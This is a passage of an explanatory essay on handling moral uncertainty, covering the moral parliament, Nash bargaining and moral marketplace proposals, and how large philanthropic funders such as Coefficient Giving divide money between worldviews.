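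What the argument recommends also matters. Spending part of a budget on shrimp welfare risks wasting some money. Gambling with the whole world, or stealing in order to give, could do irreversible harm if the reasoning is wrong, and people who persuade themselves to do such things have usually made a mistake. These differences are a principled reason to refuse the gamble while still funding some strange causes. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend on those causes, and two donors with the same credences could reasonably stop following such arguments at different points.

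## Can rival theories vote or bargain instead?

When a person maximizes expected choiceworthiness, theories with higher stakes have more influence, so even a very unlikely theory can determine her choice. Several philosophers propose instead to fix each theory's influence in advance, in proportion to her credence in it. She then imagines people who each fully believe one of the theories, and asks what they would agree to do.

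### The moral parliament

In the moral parliament, as Newberry and Ord describe it, a person imagines an assembly of, say, a hundred delegates. If she has a credence of 0.7 in a theory, 70 of them represent it. When she faces a decision, the delegates first negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option.

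Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under plurality voting, a bloc of 51 delegates could ignore the other 49 on every question. With proportional chances, even a bloc of ten has a one in ten chance of winning, which gives the other delegates a reason to bargain with it.

Suppose that 70 delegates represent one theory and 30 represent another. Option A is worth 10 on the majority's theory and 0 on the minority's, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 9 and 8. If all the delegates vote for their favourites, A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so the majority can expect 7 on average and the minority 3. If they all vote for C, the majority gets 9 and the minority 8. The majority therefore has good reason to accept C, although under plurality voting it could have won A with its own votes.

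A lottery sometimes selects an option that almost every delegate strongly opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that there will be a lottery, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Real politicians would eventually notice, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume that they don't.

Bostrom had already included the trick in his 2009 blog post. His example is someone with a credence of 0.1 in total utilitarianism and 0.9 in egoism. Her parliament would mostly have her live for herself but would make concessions on whatever the utilitarian delegates thought especially important. She might give part of her income to research on existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

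The trick protects a minority only when the delegates can make a deal. If A and B were the only options and nothing else were on the agenda, the 70 delegates would win every time, and the other 30 would have only a threat that never comes true. The result would then be the same as under My Favourite Option. Minorities do better when the delegates consider several decisions together, because a minority can give way on issues it considers minor in return for support on those it considers serious.

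Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging would miss. Suppose A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on the other, B is worth 1 and 10, and C is worth 5 on both. The weighted scores of A and B add up to 11 however a person weights the two theories, so one of them is at least 5.5 and beats C. She would never choose C by averaging, even though it is the only option that does not score badly on either theory. But the delegates probably wouldn't choose it either. If the two sides were equal in size, a 50–50 lottery between A and B would be worth 5.5 to each on average. They would settle for C only if they were especially keen to avoid the worst result.

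### Problems that Newberry and Ord admit

A parliament can give inconsistent advice across different choices. Two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. My Favourite Option led Ursula in the same kind of circle.

It is also unclear how much a parliament should decide at one sitting. It could consider one dinner, all of a person's dinners or her whole life. If it decides one choice at a time, her choices may together be worse, on every theory she finds plausible, than another series she could have chosen. A single sitting for her whole life would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear.

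They regard some inconsistency as nearly unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. Nick Beckstead had shown that every approach to factual uncertainty is either reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices. That makes the parliament's cycles easier to accept, but someone who minds the cycles more than fanaticism has a reason to go back to averaging.

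Finally, there is no agreed model of an ideal parliament. Expected choiceworthiness draws on a theory of choice that most decision theorists accept, whereas real parliaments differ from one another in almost every respect. Newberry and Ord think that specifying the moral parliament completely may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. They also show that, depending on its rules, a parliament can reproduce rival approaches. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. Under My Favourite Option, delegates approve every option they find acceptable and may not make deals. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness amounts to having each delegate score every option and choosing the one with the highest total.

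### Nash's formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the negotiations precise by using a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the parties failed to agree. For each option, a person works out how much better it is than the disagreement point on each theory, raises that gain to the power of her credence in the theory, and multiplies the results. With two theories, she chooses the option *a* that maximizes

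(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

where u is the option's value on a theory, d is the value of the disagreement point and p is her credence. If her credences are equal, she simply chooses the largest product of gains. This favours options that offer something to everyone, since gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while gains of 2 and 8 have a product of 16.

Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and she needs no exchange rate between theories. Splitting a theory into two identical versions also leaves the ranking unchanged, because the two versions' exponents add up to the original exponent, so the formula avoids the counting problem that affects My Favourite Theory.

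But the disagreement point is hard to identify. When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a strike, but moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates for the disagreement point: giving each theory its worst available result, holding a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals one's credence in it, and doing nothing.

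Their example of a grantmaker called Abdullah shows why this matters. He is divided between two versions of utilitarianism and has received four applications.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

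Suppose his credences are equal and the disagreement point is each theory's worst result. Among the first three applications, the worst results are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease offers gains of 5 and 9, which multiply to a score of 45, while the other two score zero. If he includes the rat experiments, the worst results are −50 and 0. The cash transfers now score 60 × 10 = 600 and the eradication scores 65 × 9 = 585, so he should switch to the cash transfers because of an application he would never fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring such hopeless options when fixing the disagreement point. Variance normalization has the same flaw and the same remedy.

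They are more troubled by how the formula handles compromise. James wants to divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare because he is unsure how to weigh them. If the value of his donations rises in proportion to the money, the formula can support a split, whereas expected choiceworthiness can support one only as a tie. But tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole budget to the winner has the same average value on each theory as the split, so the formula rates the two equally, even though few people who want to split a donation would be equally happy to toss a coin.

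The formula also doesn't always prevent fanaticism. If failing to agree would be disastrous on the likely theory but hardly matter on the unlikely one, the likely theory is in a weak bargaining position. Suppose the likely theory would lose 1 unit by giving way completely, and a further 1,000 if bargaining broke down. For the unlikely theory, a breakdown would be no worse than its rival's favourite option. The formula then selects the unlikely theory's favourite option, even if that theory has a credence of only 0.01.

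### One decision or two?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is that the advice can depend on how narrowly a person frames her decision (the problem of small worlds). For example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. Each cell lists the utilitarian value first.

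| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The utilitarian view slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction work. The common-sense view strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping homeless people. If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, the formula's answer is to toss a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average under both theories. If she considers them together, its answer is to let the two die and fund the extinction work, which is worth 9 under both.

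If the two theories shared this scale and Jenny maximized expected choiceworthiness, she would get the second answer however she framed the problem. But someone using the formula has to decide how much of their life to consider at once. They can't consider all of it, and any smaller portion seems arbitrary.

In a 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. By the time the paper appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they considered it an open question which was better.

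### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep Nash's formula but take their disagreement point from markets instead of parliaments. In their main example, "Torn Up", Jane is going to give away her fortune and is torn between two theories. Under the first, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and under the second, local soup kitchens. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and that under each theory, the charity she should fund is five times as good per dollar as the other.

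If she spends *d* per cent of the money on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, the gift is worth 5d + (100 − d), or 100 + 4d, on the first theory. On the second it is worth d + 5(100 − d), or 500 − 4d. Its expected choiceworthiness is therefore

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

The score rises with every extra dollar for deworming, so she should give everything to deworming. A 60–40 split would score 308, compared with 340 for deworming alone.

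Kaczmarek and colleagues think that Jane should split the money 60–40, and suspect that many people would agree. Their proposal, Moral Marketplace Theory, explains why. Jane imagines that each theory has a representative who owns a share of her money equal to her credence in the theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other, but they sign a contract only if both gain. In "Torn Up" they have nothing to trade, so one spends 60 per cent of the money on deworming and the other spends 40 per cent on soup kitchens.

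This seems to treat moral doubt differently from factual doubt. If Jane were sure that she should help as many children as possible and thought one charity 60 per cent likely to be the better one, giving 40 per cent to the other would usually be a mistake. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the two kinds of doubt differ because rival moral theories may have no common measure. They also find looking for the best compromise between moral theories more attractive than looking for the best gamble. They claim only to have shown that the case for expected choiceworthiness is still open, not to have refuted it.

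The marketplace also limits the power of extreme or demanding theories. In "Lives or Souls", a donor with a credence of 0.001 in the religion would give a thousandth of her money to the hell charity. George, who is saving for his dream car, would have to give away only the share of his savings that matches his credence in Singer's view. If that credence is 0.1, he gives a tenth of these savings and a tenth of any later savings, so he is never pushed step by step towards giving everything. He may donate the rest or spend it on the car, because the representative of common-sense morality regards both as equally acceptable.

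### Why both sides buy bed nets

Simply dividing money in proportion to credence can be wasteful. In "Procreation", Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people, even happy ones. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares of her money that go to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the two theories these functions:

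Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends her half on her favourite programme, the effects cancel out, leaving a result worth 0 on both theories. If they both buy nets, the result is worth 3 on both, but neither will buy them without a contract. The utilitarian gains 5 and loses 1.5 by moving her half from nets to fertility, whatever her counterpart does, and the anti-natalist can reason in the same way. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an "Each-We Dilemma", because each party does what is best by her own standards but together they do worse. Toby Ord had recommended similar deals between real people who hold different moral views, which he called "moral trade".

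The disagreement point is the half-and-half split, worth 0 to each side, so Nash's formula multiplies the two functions:

(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

The first term is largest when all the money goes to nets, and the second is zero when the other two shares are equal. The best contract is therefore m = 1, with nothing for fertility or contraception.

Jane would still buy nets if she multiplied all the anti-natalist's numbers by ten, but she would give everything to contraception if she treated the new numbers as comparable and maximized expected choiceworthiness.

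The contract changes if her credences are unequal. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in total utilitarianism. Without a deal, 90 per cent of her money goes to fertility and 10 per cent to contraception. This split is worth 8 on the utilitarian view and −8 on the other. The utilitarian representative will no longer agree to spend everything on nets, because that would be worth only 3 on the utilitarian view. But both sides gain if all the contraception money and some of the fertility money go to nets instead. Under Nash's formula, about 78 per cent would go to fertility and 22 per cent to nets.

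Kaczmarek and colleagues use the version of the formula without credences as exponents, because credences already determine how much each representative owns. If nine equally likely versions of total utilitarianism, all with the same values, each had a representative, their gains would count nine times in the product, and the fertility share would rise to about 83 per cent. So the counting problem that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version avoids returns in a mild form whenever there are gains to divide.

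### When the choice cannot be divided

Most moral choices cannot be divided like a sum of money. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man with a heavy backpack in front of it. You have a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires you to push him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. Holding him halfway over the track would still violate his rights, so it would not be a compromise.

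For such cases, each representative receives a lottery ticket instead of money. Her chance of deciding what you do equals your credence in her theory. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what they will do if they win. In one example, a quarry disaster traps ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. You can block either shaft completely and save the animals in it, or partly block both and kill all the animals. If you do nothing, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive.

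You are equally divided between Peter Singer's view, which gives all the animals the same weight, and Shelly Kagan's, which gives a canary's life a quarter of the weight of a giraffe's. Splitting your bricks in proportion to your credences would kill every animal. If the representatives relied on the lottery, either the giraffes or the canaries would survive, with equal probability, for an average value of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9 (the paper's table has 16 and 8, which does not affect the outcome). Both representatives therefore agree in advance to leave both shafts open, whoever wins the lottery.

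The same method gives the intuitive answer for Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine, which is to split the drug. Splitting it is worth 49 on the theory that a chimpanzee's welfare has no value and 98 on the theory that it has full value. A fair lottery would be worth 25 on the first theory and 75 on the second, so both representatives would agree to split the drug.

No deal is possible in the trolley case, so there is a 10 per cent chance that you push the man. One of the three philosophers finds it plausible to let chance decide, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which you do whatever the imagined lottery would be most likely to select once the contracts are in place, so you would leave the man alone. They defend this version by saying that a theory of this kind is supposed to recommend a definite course of action. But when no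 deal is possible, it always selects the option with the most credence, as the parliament's hidden lottery does, however much is at stake for the other theories.

### How far ahead should the bargaining look?

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem of small worlds with a principle they call decisionism. On this view, a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide about the two lives and the $1 million together, so she should consider all four combinations and choose to let the two die and fund the extinction work. She need not plan every choice for the rest of her life, because she cannot settle them all now.

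This is less arbitrary than choosing a frame by convenience, but it needs an account of what it means to be able to decide on something, which they leave to others. It also makes the advice depend on when news arrives. Suppose Jenny hears about the $1 million only after she has dealt with the people in danger. Each decision is then an even split with nothing to trade, so either option is permissible both times. She could kill the one person and later support homeless people. Both theories rank that combination far below the plan she would have chosen had she heard earlier.

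Harry Lloyd, one of the three, had proposed a way around this in 2022 in his property rights theory, which the marketplace partly builds on. Its representatives also own shares of a person's resources, but these include her working hours as well as her money, and the representatives make contracts about choices she has yet to face. In Lloyd's example, Kathleen is divided between two theories. One implies that the world most needs her climate research, and the other that it most needs her donations to global health. The climate representative might buy some of the other's working hours with its share of her wages. Kathleen would then spend more of her career on research and give everything she earned to health charities.

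In another of Lloyd's examples, a person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now, on D or E, and 100 later, on E or F. The first theory values each unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1. The second values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. If the theories' representatives never trade, the result is worth 750 on each theory. If the first theory's representative instead controls all the money now and the second's controls all of it later, each has the most influence over the choice that matters most to its theory. The person then buys only D now and only F later, which is worth 1,100 on each theory.

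When the person learns something new or changes her credences, Lloyd would have her redo the bargaining over all her choices so far, as if she had always known and believed what she does now. This stops her old opinions from binding her. Under this rule, Jenny would also fund the extinction work once she learned about the money, whatever she had already done.

Lloyd replaces Nash's formula with a rule based on rankings. The rule considers only deals that everyone accepts over no deal and that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. For each of these deals, each representative works out what fraction of them she likes no better than that one. The rule selects the deal whose lowest fraction is highest. If three representatives rank the possible deals, from best to worst, X, Y, Z, then Z, Y, X, then Y, X, Z, the winner is Y, because nobody puts it last. The rule can therefore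 include theories that only rank the options, which the marketplace leaves out for simplicity.

Lloyd also explains why the disagreement point should be a fair share of the money rather than a fair chance of getting all of it. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in a risk-averse theory that favours global health, and 0.4 in a theory that favours future generations and is not risk-averse. The health representative might think 36 per cent of the money for certain is as good as a 60 per cent chance of all of it. If disagreement led to a lottery, she would accept a poor deal to avoid the risk, and health would get only about half the money under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula. It is hard to see why a theory should get less money because it is risk-averse. If the disagreement point were a fair share, she could spend 60 per cent of the money on health even without a deal.

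All this makes the theory complex. Lloyd accepts that it is difficult to apply and suggests that people could use a simpler procedure that roughly approximates it, but leaves that procedure for later work.

### Which stakes get lost

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two ways a decision can have high stakes. It can matter more than most other decisions according to the same theory, or it can matter more according to one theory than according to another. Bargaining can account for the first kind of stakes but is designed to exclude the second.

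In one of their examples, a person has a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is fine and 0.4 that it is as bad as cannibalism, and she only slightly prefers the taste of meat. If dinner is the only decision and her slight preference counts as a reason, the marketplace gives meat a 60 per cent chance or, in its second version, recommends eating it. If the theories' representatives can also bargain over other matters, the permissive theory's representative should be willing to give up its say over dinner in exchange for a small concession. The person would then eat vegetables and, perhaps, do slightly less of something else that the stricter theory recommends. Bargaining gives the sensible answer here as long as the stricter theory's representative has something to offer in return and the person can decide on both matters at once.

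No trade can help when less is at stake on one theory than on the other. Suppose that, in a variant of "Torn Up", soup kitchens are only a tenth better than deworming on the second theory, while deworming is still five times as good as soup kitchens on the first. Jane would still spend $40 of every $100 she gave away on soup kitchens. Suppose also that a dollar given to the less favoured charity is worth one unit on each theory, and that the units are comparable. Spending the $40 on soup kitchens rather than deworming is then 4 units better if the second theory is true, and 160 units worse if the first is.

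Defenders of bargaining can reply that nobody knows whether the units are comparable. That is a good reply for some pairs of theories, and expected choiceworthiness then has no numbers to average. The reply is much weaker for theories that differ in only one respect, like Susan's two views about the chimpanzee. The comparison between those views is about as clear as comparisons between moral theories get, and a person who bargains would be ignoring information about what matters.

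The marketplace's result also depends heavily on whether a doubt is moral or factual. If it is factual, a single representative holds all the person's money and can put it wherever it does the most good on average. If it is moral, two representatives split the money. Sophie could not tell which kind of doubt she had about chickens, so she would not know how to divide a donation between hens and people.

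## How do funders divide money between moral worldviews?

Large funders must decide how much to spend on hens and how much on people, whether or not philosophers agree on how to weigh moral theories. Open Philanthropy, one of the two largest funders in effective altruism, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It practises worldview diversification, dividing its budget among several plausible worldviews instead of backing only the one that looks best. A worldview is a set of moral, factual and methodological assumptions that favours certain causes, so the policy responds to doubts about facts and methods as well as values.

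### The argument of 2016

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*. He began with the case against it. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25 per cent better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years (200 × 2 × 0.25), so each one costs a cent.

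The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times as good as the nets if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, 100 times as good if it counts for a hundredth as much, and worthless if it counts for nothing. The two causes are about equally good only if the true weight falls in a narrow range, so one is probably far better than the other. A donor who wants to do the most good on average might give everything to the cause that is her best guess. Unlike an investor, she doesn't risk bankruptcy if she guesses wrong.

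Karnofsky gave two main reasons for spreading the money anyway. He was deeply unsure which worldview was best, and could imagine settling on any of several after further thought. He also expected diminishing returns. In causes such as farm animal welfare, he thought a funder could spend tens of millions of dollars a year well, but ten times as much might achieve only twice as much good.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among ten worldviews. Spending $10 million on the best one does 5 units of good, and spending it on any of the others does 1. Suppose also that spending ten times as much on a worldview always does twice as much good. If she puts everything into the best one, she achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units. If she divides the money equally, she achieves 5 + 9 = 14. The most she can achieve is nearly 16 units, by giving about $53 million to the best worldview and about $5 million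 to each of the others.

The argument fails when one worldview has a much higher expected value than the others. If one cause is a thousand times as good as another at equal budgets, then on the same assumption about returns, a funder should give the weaker cause only about $1 in every $20,000. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews of similar expected value, and he thought the plausible ones were roughly similar. His figures for hens do not support that, because even a 10% credence that hens count as much as humans would make the campaigns 1,000 times as good as the nets in expectation. He reached his view because he distrusted calculations of this kind, and he also doubted that anyone could meaningfully compare the good done under different moral values.

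His other main argument, which doesn't depend on such a comparison, supposes that people with different values have to agree on how to use money before they know how much each of them will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest should support everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's rough figures, the rich person would achieve about half as much for her own cause as she could have, but people would gain a great deal for their causes if somebody else turned out to be rich. The argument's weakness is that Good Ventures already has the money and never made such an agreement. Karnofsky thought that a funder should honour it anyway, because people would have agreed to it.

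Karnofsky also gave practical reasons for dividing money between worldviews. A funder with staff in many fields can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind. It can also advise donors who have different values, and it learns more about its own judgement from ten long shots than from one. He did not recommend the policy to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

None of this determined how much each worldview should get. Open Philanthropy funded each cause until the returns fell steeply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere, with cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark. At the time it had enough money for every grant that met its standards, so funding one worldview hardly reduced the money for the others.

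### Separate budgets

As it prepared to give more, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own way of judging grants. Some buckets would be for improving the long-term future, and others for nearer-term benefits, either to humans alone or to animals as well. It had only rough expectations for the amounts and did not calculate them with a formula. It expected to recommend at least half of the capital for the long-term buckets and about a tenth for "straightforward charity", such as GiveWell's recommendations. It also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year each on science and policy, largely to build up expertise.

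Open Philanthropy used separate buckets partly because of the problem Harry faced over his chicken dinner, that the result depends on whether the value of a human or of a chicken is held fixed. Fixing the human value would send most of the near-term money to chickens. Open Philanthropy found this option more intuitive but saw no principle for choosing between the two.

Open Philanthropy was also attracted to a rule for exceptional opportunities, under which a funder gives up a modest, ordinary amount of good on one worldview to do a huge and unusual amount on another. In its example, a dollar spent on hens improves 1,000 hen-years, and a hen-year counts for 0.5 per cent of a human year, so the dollar does as much good as improving five human years. GiveWell's charities need $500 to improve one human year. Then a medical project appears that would improve two million human years for $1 million,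 or two for each dollar. This is 1,000 times better than the usual human-centred grant but still less than half as good as the work on hens. A funder who maximized a single total would turn the project down, but Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. Under the rule, funders compare each grant with what is normal for its own worldview, so they need no exchange rate between hens and people, but someone has to decide what counts as unusual.

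### Four worldviews and no common currency

*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, describes four worldviews. One favours measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often for very poor people. The other three favour preventing global catastrophes, speeding up scientific and technological progress, and including animals in moral concern. The funder earlier supported science as a programme, for practical reasons, and now treats it as a separate worldview.

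The main justification has also changed. In 2016, Karnofsky put expected value first and mentioned incommensurable values as a reason to doubt that argument. Coefficient Giving now considers incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify. It rejects the value of saving a human life as a common scale, because worldviews differ on what kind of thing matters, not only on how much. It keeps diminishing returns as an argument for people who do believe in a common scale, and no longer mentions the imagined agreement between people with different values. It says it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, accepts that it will not maximize impact by any single standard, and does not claim to have a precise formula.

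Incommensurability explains why a funder might refuse to rank the worldviews, but dividing money according to their credibility requires a further principle. The moral marketplace supplies one, but it is meant for moral uncertainty, and these four worldviews also differ over facts and methods. For example, two people could value future generations equally and still disagree about whether anyone can reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A funder could handle that disagreement by averaging, because it involves nothing incommensurable.

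### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports giving of over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 per cent above the year before. Grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. The letter does not divide the total by worldview, so outsiders cannot compare each worldview's share with how credible the funder considers it. A reader of an annual review by Open Philanthropy (2024) had already complained that it again did not address the split between human and animal work.

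Others have tried to work out the shares from public records. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* combines several funders' grant databases, but one commenter warned that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The update's first figures showed total funding declining since 2022, but additional sources later contradicted this.

The largest recent change had little to do with moral credences. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it gave to all causes in 2025. Even if everything else it funds in 2026 came to $1.5 billion, GiveWell's share would be 40 per cent, compared with the tenth that Open Philanthropy once had in mind for straightforward charity. (That figure was a share of its capital, not of one year's grants.)

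Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to an expectation that Good Ventures and other donors will have much more to give in future. Grants should then do more good now than later, when more money will be available for the same opportunities. Rapid progress in AI also played a part, because it might make the world so much richer that poor people need less help later. *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), also by Coefficient Giving, calls the increase a one-off and says the expected money may never arrive. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) concludes that AI wealth and short AI timelines now determine the budgets for bed nets and vaccinations.

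Within global health, Coefficient Giving follows a clear rule. It tries to make the last dollar it gives through GiveWell do as much good as the last dollar it spends on its own health and wellbeing grants. It halved the standard for those grants, from 2,000 to 1,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, the new standard means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants also add modestly valuable diversification, but Otis Reid, who runs the health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for those advantages.

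The rule is less clear between causes. In his annual letter, Berger says that the organization has tried to equalize returns within cause areas and "sometimes across" them. To equalize returns between helping hens and helping people, it would need the common measure of value that it rejects in its statement on worldviews.

### Do fixed shares waste money?

Nuño Sempere argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) that a funder who gives each cause a fixed amount every year will miss chances to do better on all of them. Suppose that in the first year another $1 million for health would do 10 units of good, while the last $1 million for animals does only 2. In the second year, another $1 million for animals would do 6 units, while the last $1 million for health does 5. If the funder moves $1 million from animals to health in the first year and $1 million back in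 the second, health gains 10 units and loses 5, for a net gain of 5, and animals lose 2 and gain 6, for a net gain of 4.

The funder left the money where it was in both years. In the first year, it acted as if one unit of good for animals were worth at least 5 units for health, and in the second, as if it were worth at most five sixths of a unit for health. No consistent exchange rate fits both choices. This objection is powerful because it doesn't depend on a view about how much animals matter, and even someone who thinks the two kinds of good are incommensurable should want more of both.

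Sempere acknowledges that the worldviews could trade, but thinks the exchange rates would depend on arbitrary things such as each side's negotiating position. He would rather have the funder work out how much it values results in different areas and then equalize returns across areas and years. Critics replied that a person may have several conflicting sets of values rather than a single set to discover. Sempere answered that people can estimate their values by reflection, much as they estimate probabilities.

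He also cites the plan for separate buckets as evidence that Open Philanthropy had this problem. But under that plan, each bucket held capital and could save it for better opportunities. If the animal and health buckets each spend less when opportunities are poor and more when they are good, so that each bucket's last dollar does the same amount of good every year, neither can gain by swapping money between years. The problem therefore arises mainly with fixed yearly budgets. It could still occur if a bucket runs short in an unusually good year, or if the funder keeps changing the shares.

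Finding the missed improvements would also take research. Sempere considers estimates of value fairly advanced in global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for the long-term future. He guesses that better ones would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. Better estimates of what each grant achieves would help under any moral view, but they wouldn't settle how much a hen matters.

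### Are these the right worldviews?

The philosopher Richard Chappell supports diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy chose the wrong worldviews. He sees little reason to doubt that animals and future people matter, so he questions whether a worldview that considers only humans in the near term can justify spending on global health. He is much less certain how far to trust explicit expected value calculations, and whether making people healthier and more capable does more good in the long run than simply relieving suffering.

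He would therefore divide the money among reducing suffering, reliably increasing human capacities, and funding long shots with very high potential impact. Global health would belong in the second category, because healthy people go on to help others. Pain relief for fetuses would compete with animal welfare, even though fetuses are human.

Some readers objected that a budget for growth in human capacities would not look much like present spending on global health. It might favour people likely to contribute most over those in extreme poverty, or higher birth rates over lower infant mortality. Chappell answered that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that this probably outweighs differences in what people will later contribute. Another reader pointed out that many donors value saving a human life in itself, so for them Chappell's categories leave out the moral view that justified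 the spending. Coefficient Giving's present description of its health worldview is somewhat closer to Chappell's approach, since it stresses evidence and feedback, but Coefficient Giving still has a separate worldview for animals.

In *The train to crazy town* (2026), Chappell favours giving each credible worldview a share of the money in rough proportion to its credibility, because a fallible person who maximizes expected choiceworthiness could commit all of it on the basis of one mistaken calculation. He admits the shares are partly arbitrary. He ignores how much is at stake according to each worldview, because he knows of no good way to include it without letting one worldview dominate.

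A commenter replied that maximizing expected choiceworthiness would also spread the money, and in a more principled way, if the funder modelled diminishing returns properly. Another commenter thought that almost all donors in the movement are too small to affect returns. Chappell allows that an individual might give everything to one neglected cause to balance what the rest of society does. The first commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 came to about 0.001 per cent of the world's output, so it too might do best to concentrate on what everyone else neglects.

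### A simulated parliament

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built the Moral Parliament Tool, which makes the choice of rule explicit. The tool contains a range of worldviews and 19 hypothetical projects. The researchers score each worldview from 0 to 1 on how much it values things such as different kinds of animals, people who do not yet exist, pleasure, justice and the prevention of harm. They also record its attitude to risk. Their Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values justice but not pleasure, and is very averse to risk.

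Each project has matching scores for where its benefits go, such as 90 per cent to humans and 10 per cent to birds and mammals. It also has probabilities of success, failure and harm, and a scale, which is how much good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects were fully valued. The tool combines these figures into a value for each project on each worldview. The user then fills the parliament to match her credences and picks a rule for reaching a decision.

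In one experiment, the researchers used the effective altruism movement's 2019 survey to model the movement as a parliament of moral worldviews. They gave two thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism, a quarter of them to negative versions, which aim only to reduce suffering. The survey did not show how people divided their credence among worldviews, so the researchers filled in much of the detail themselves. For example, they gave many seats to egalitarianism to represent members who focus on animals. The parliament then divided money among nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

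| Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Catastrophic-risk projects |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Something in every area, but little for standard global health |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

The delegates and projects were the same throughout, so only the rule can explain the differences. My Favourite Theory followed the largest bloc, which valued future people as much as present ones. Expected choiceworthiness favoured the projects with the highest stakes on some worldview, and ranked-choice voting favoured a project that ranked near the top on many worldviews. In the tool's version of the marketplace, each worldview's share of the money is spent separately. Nash bargaining also allows deals between worldviews, but it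 gave very similar results.

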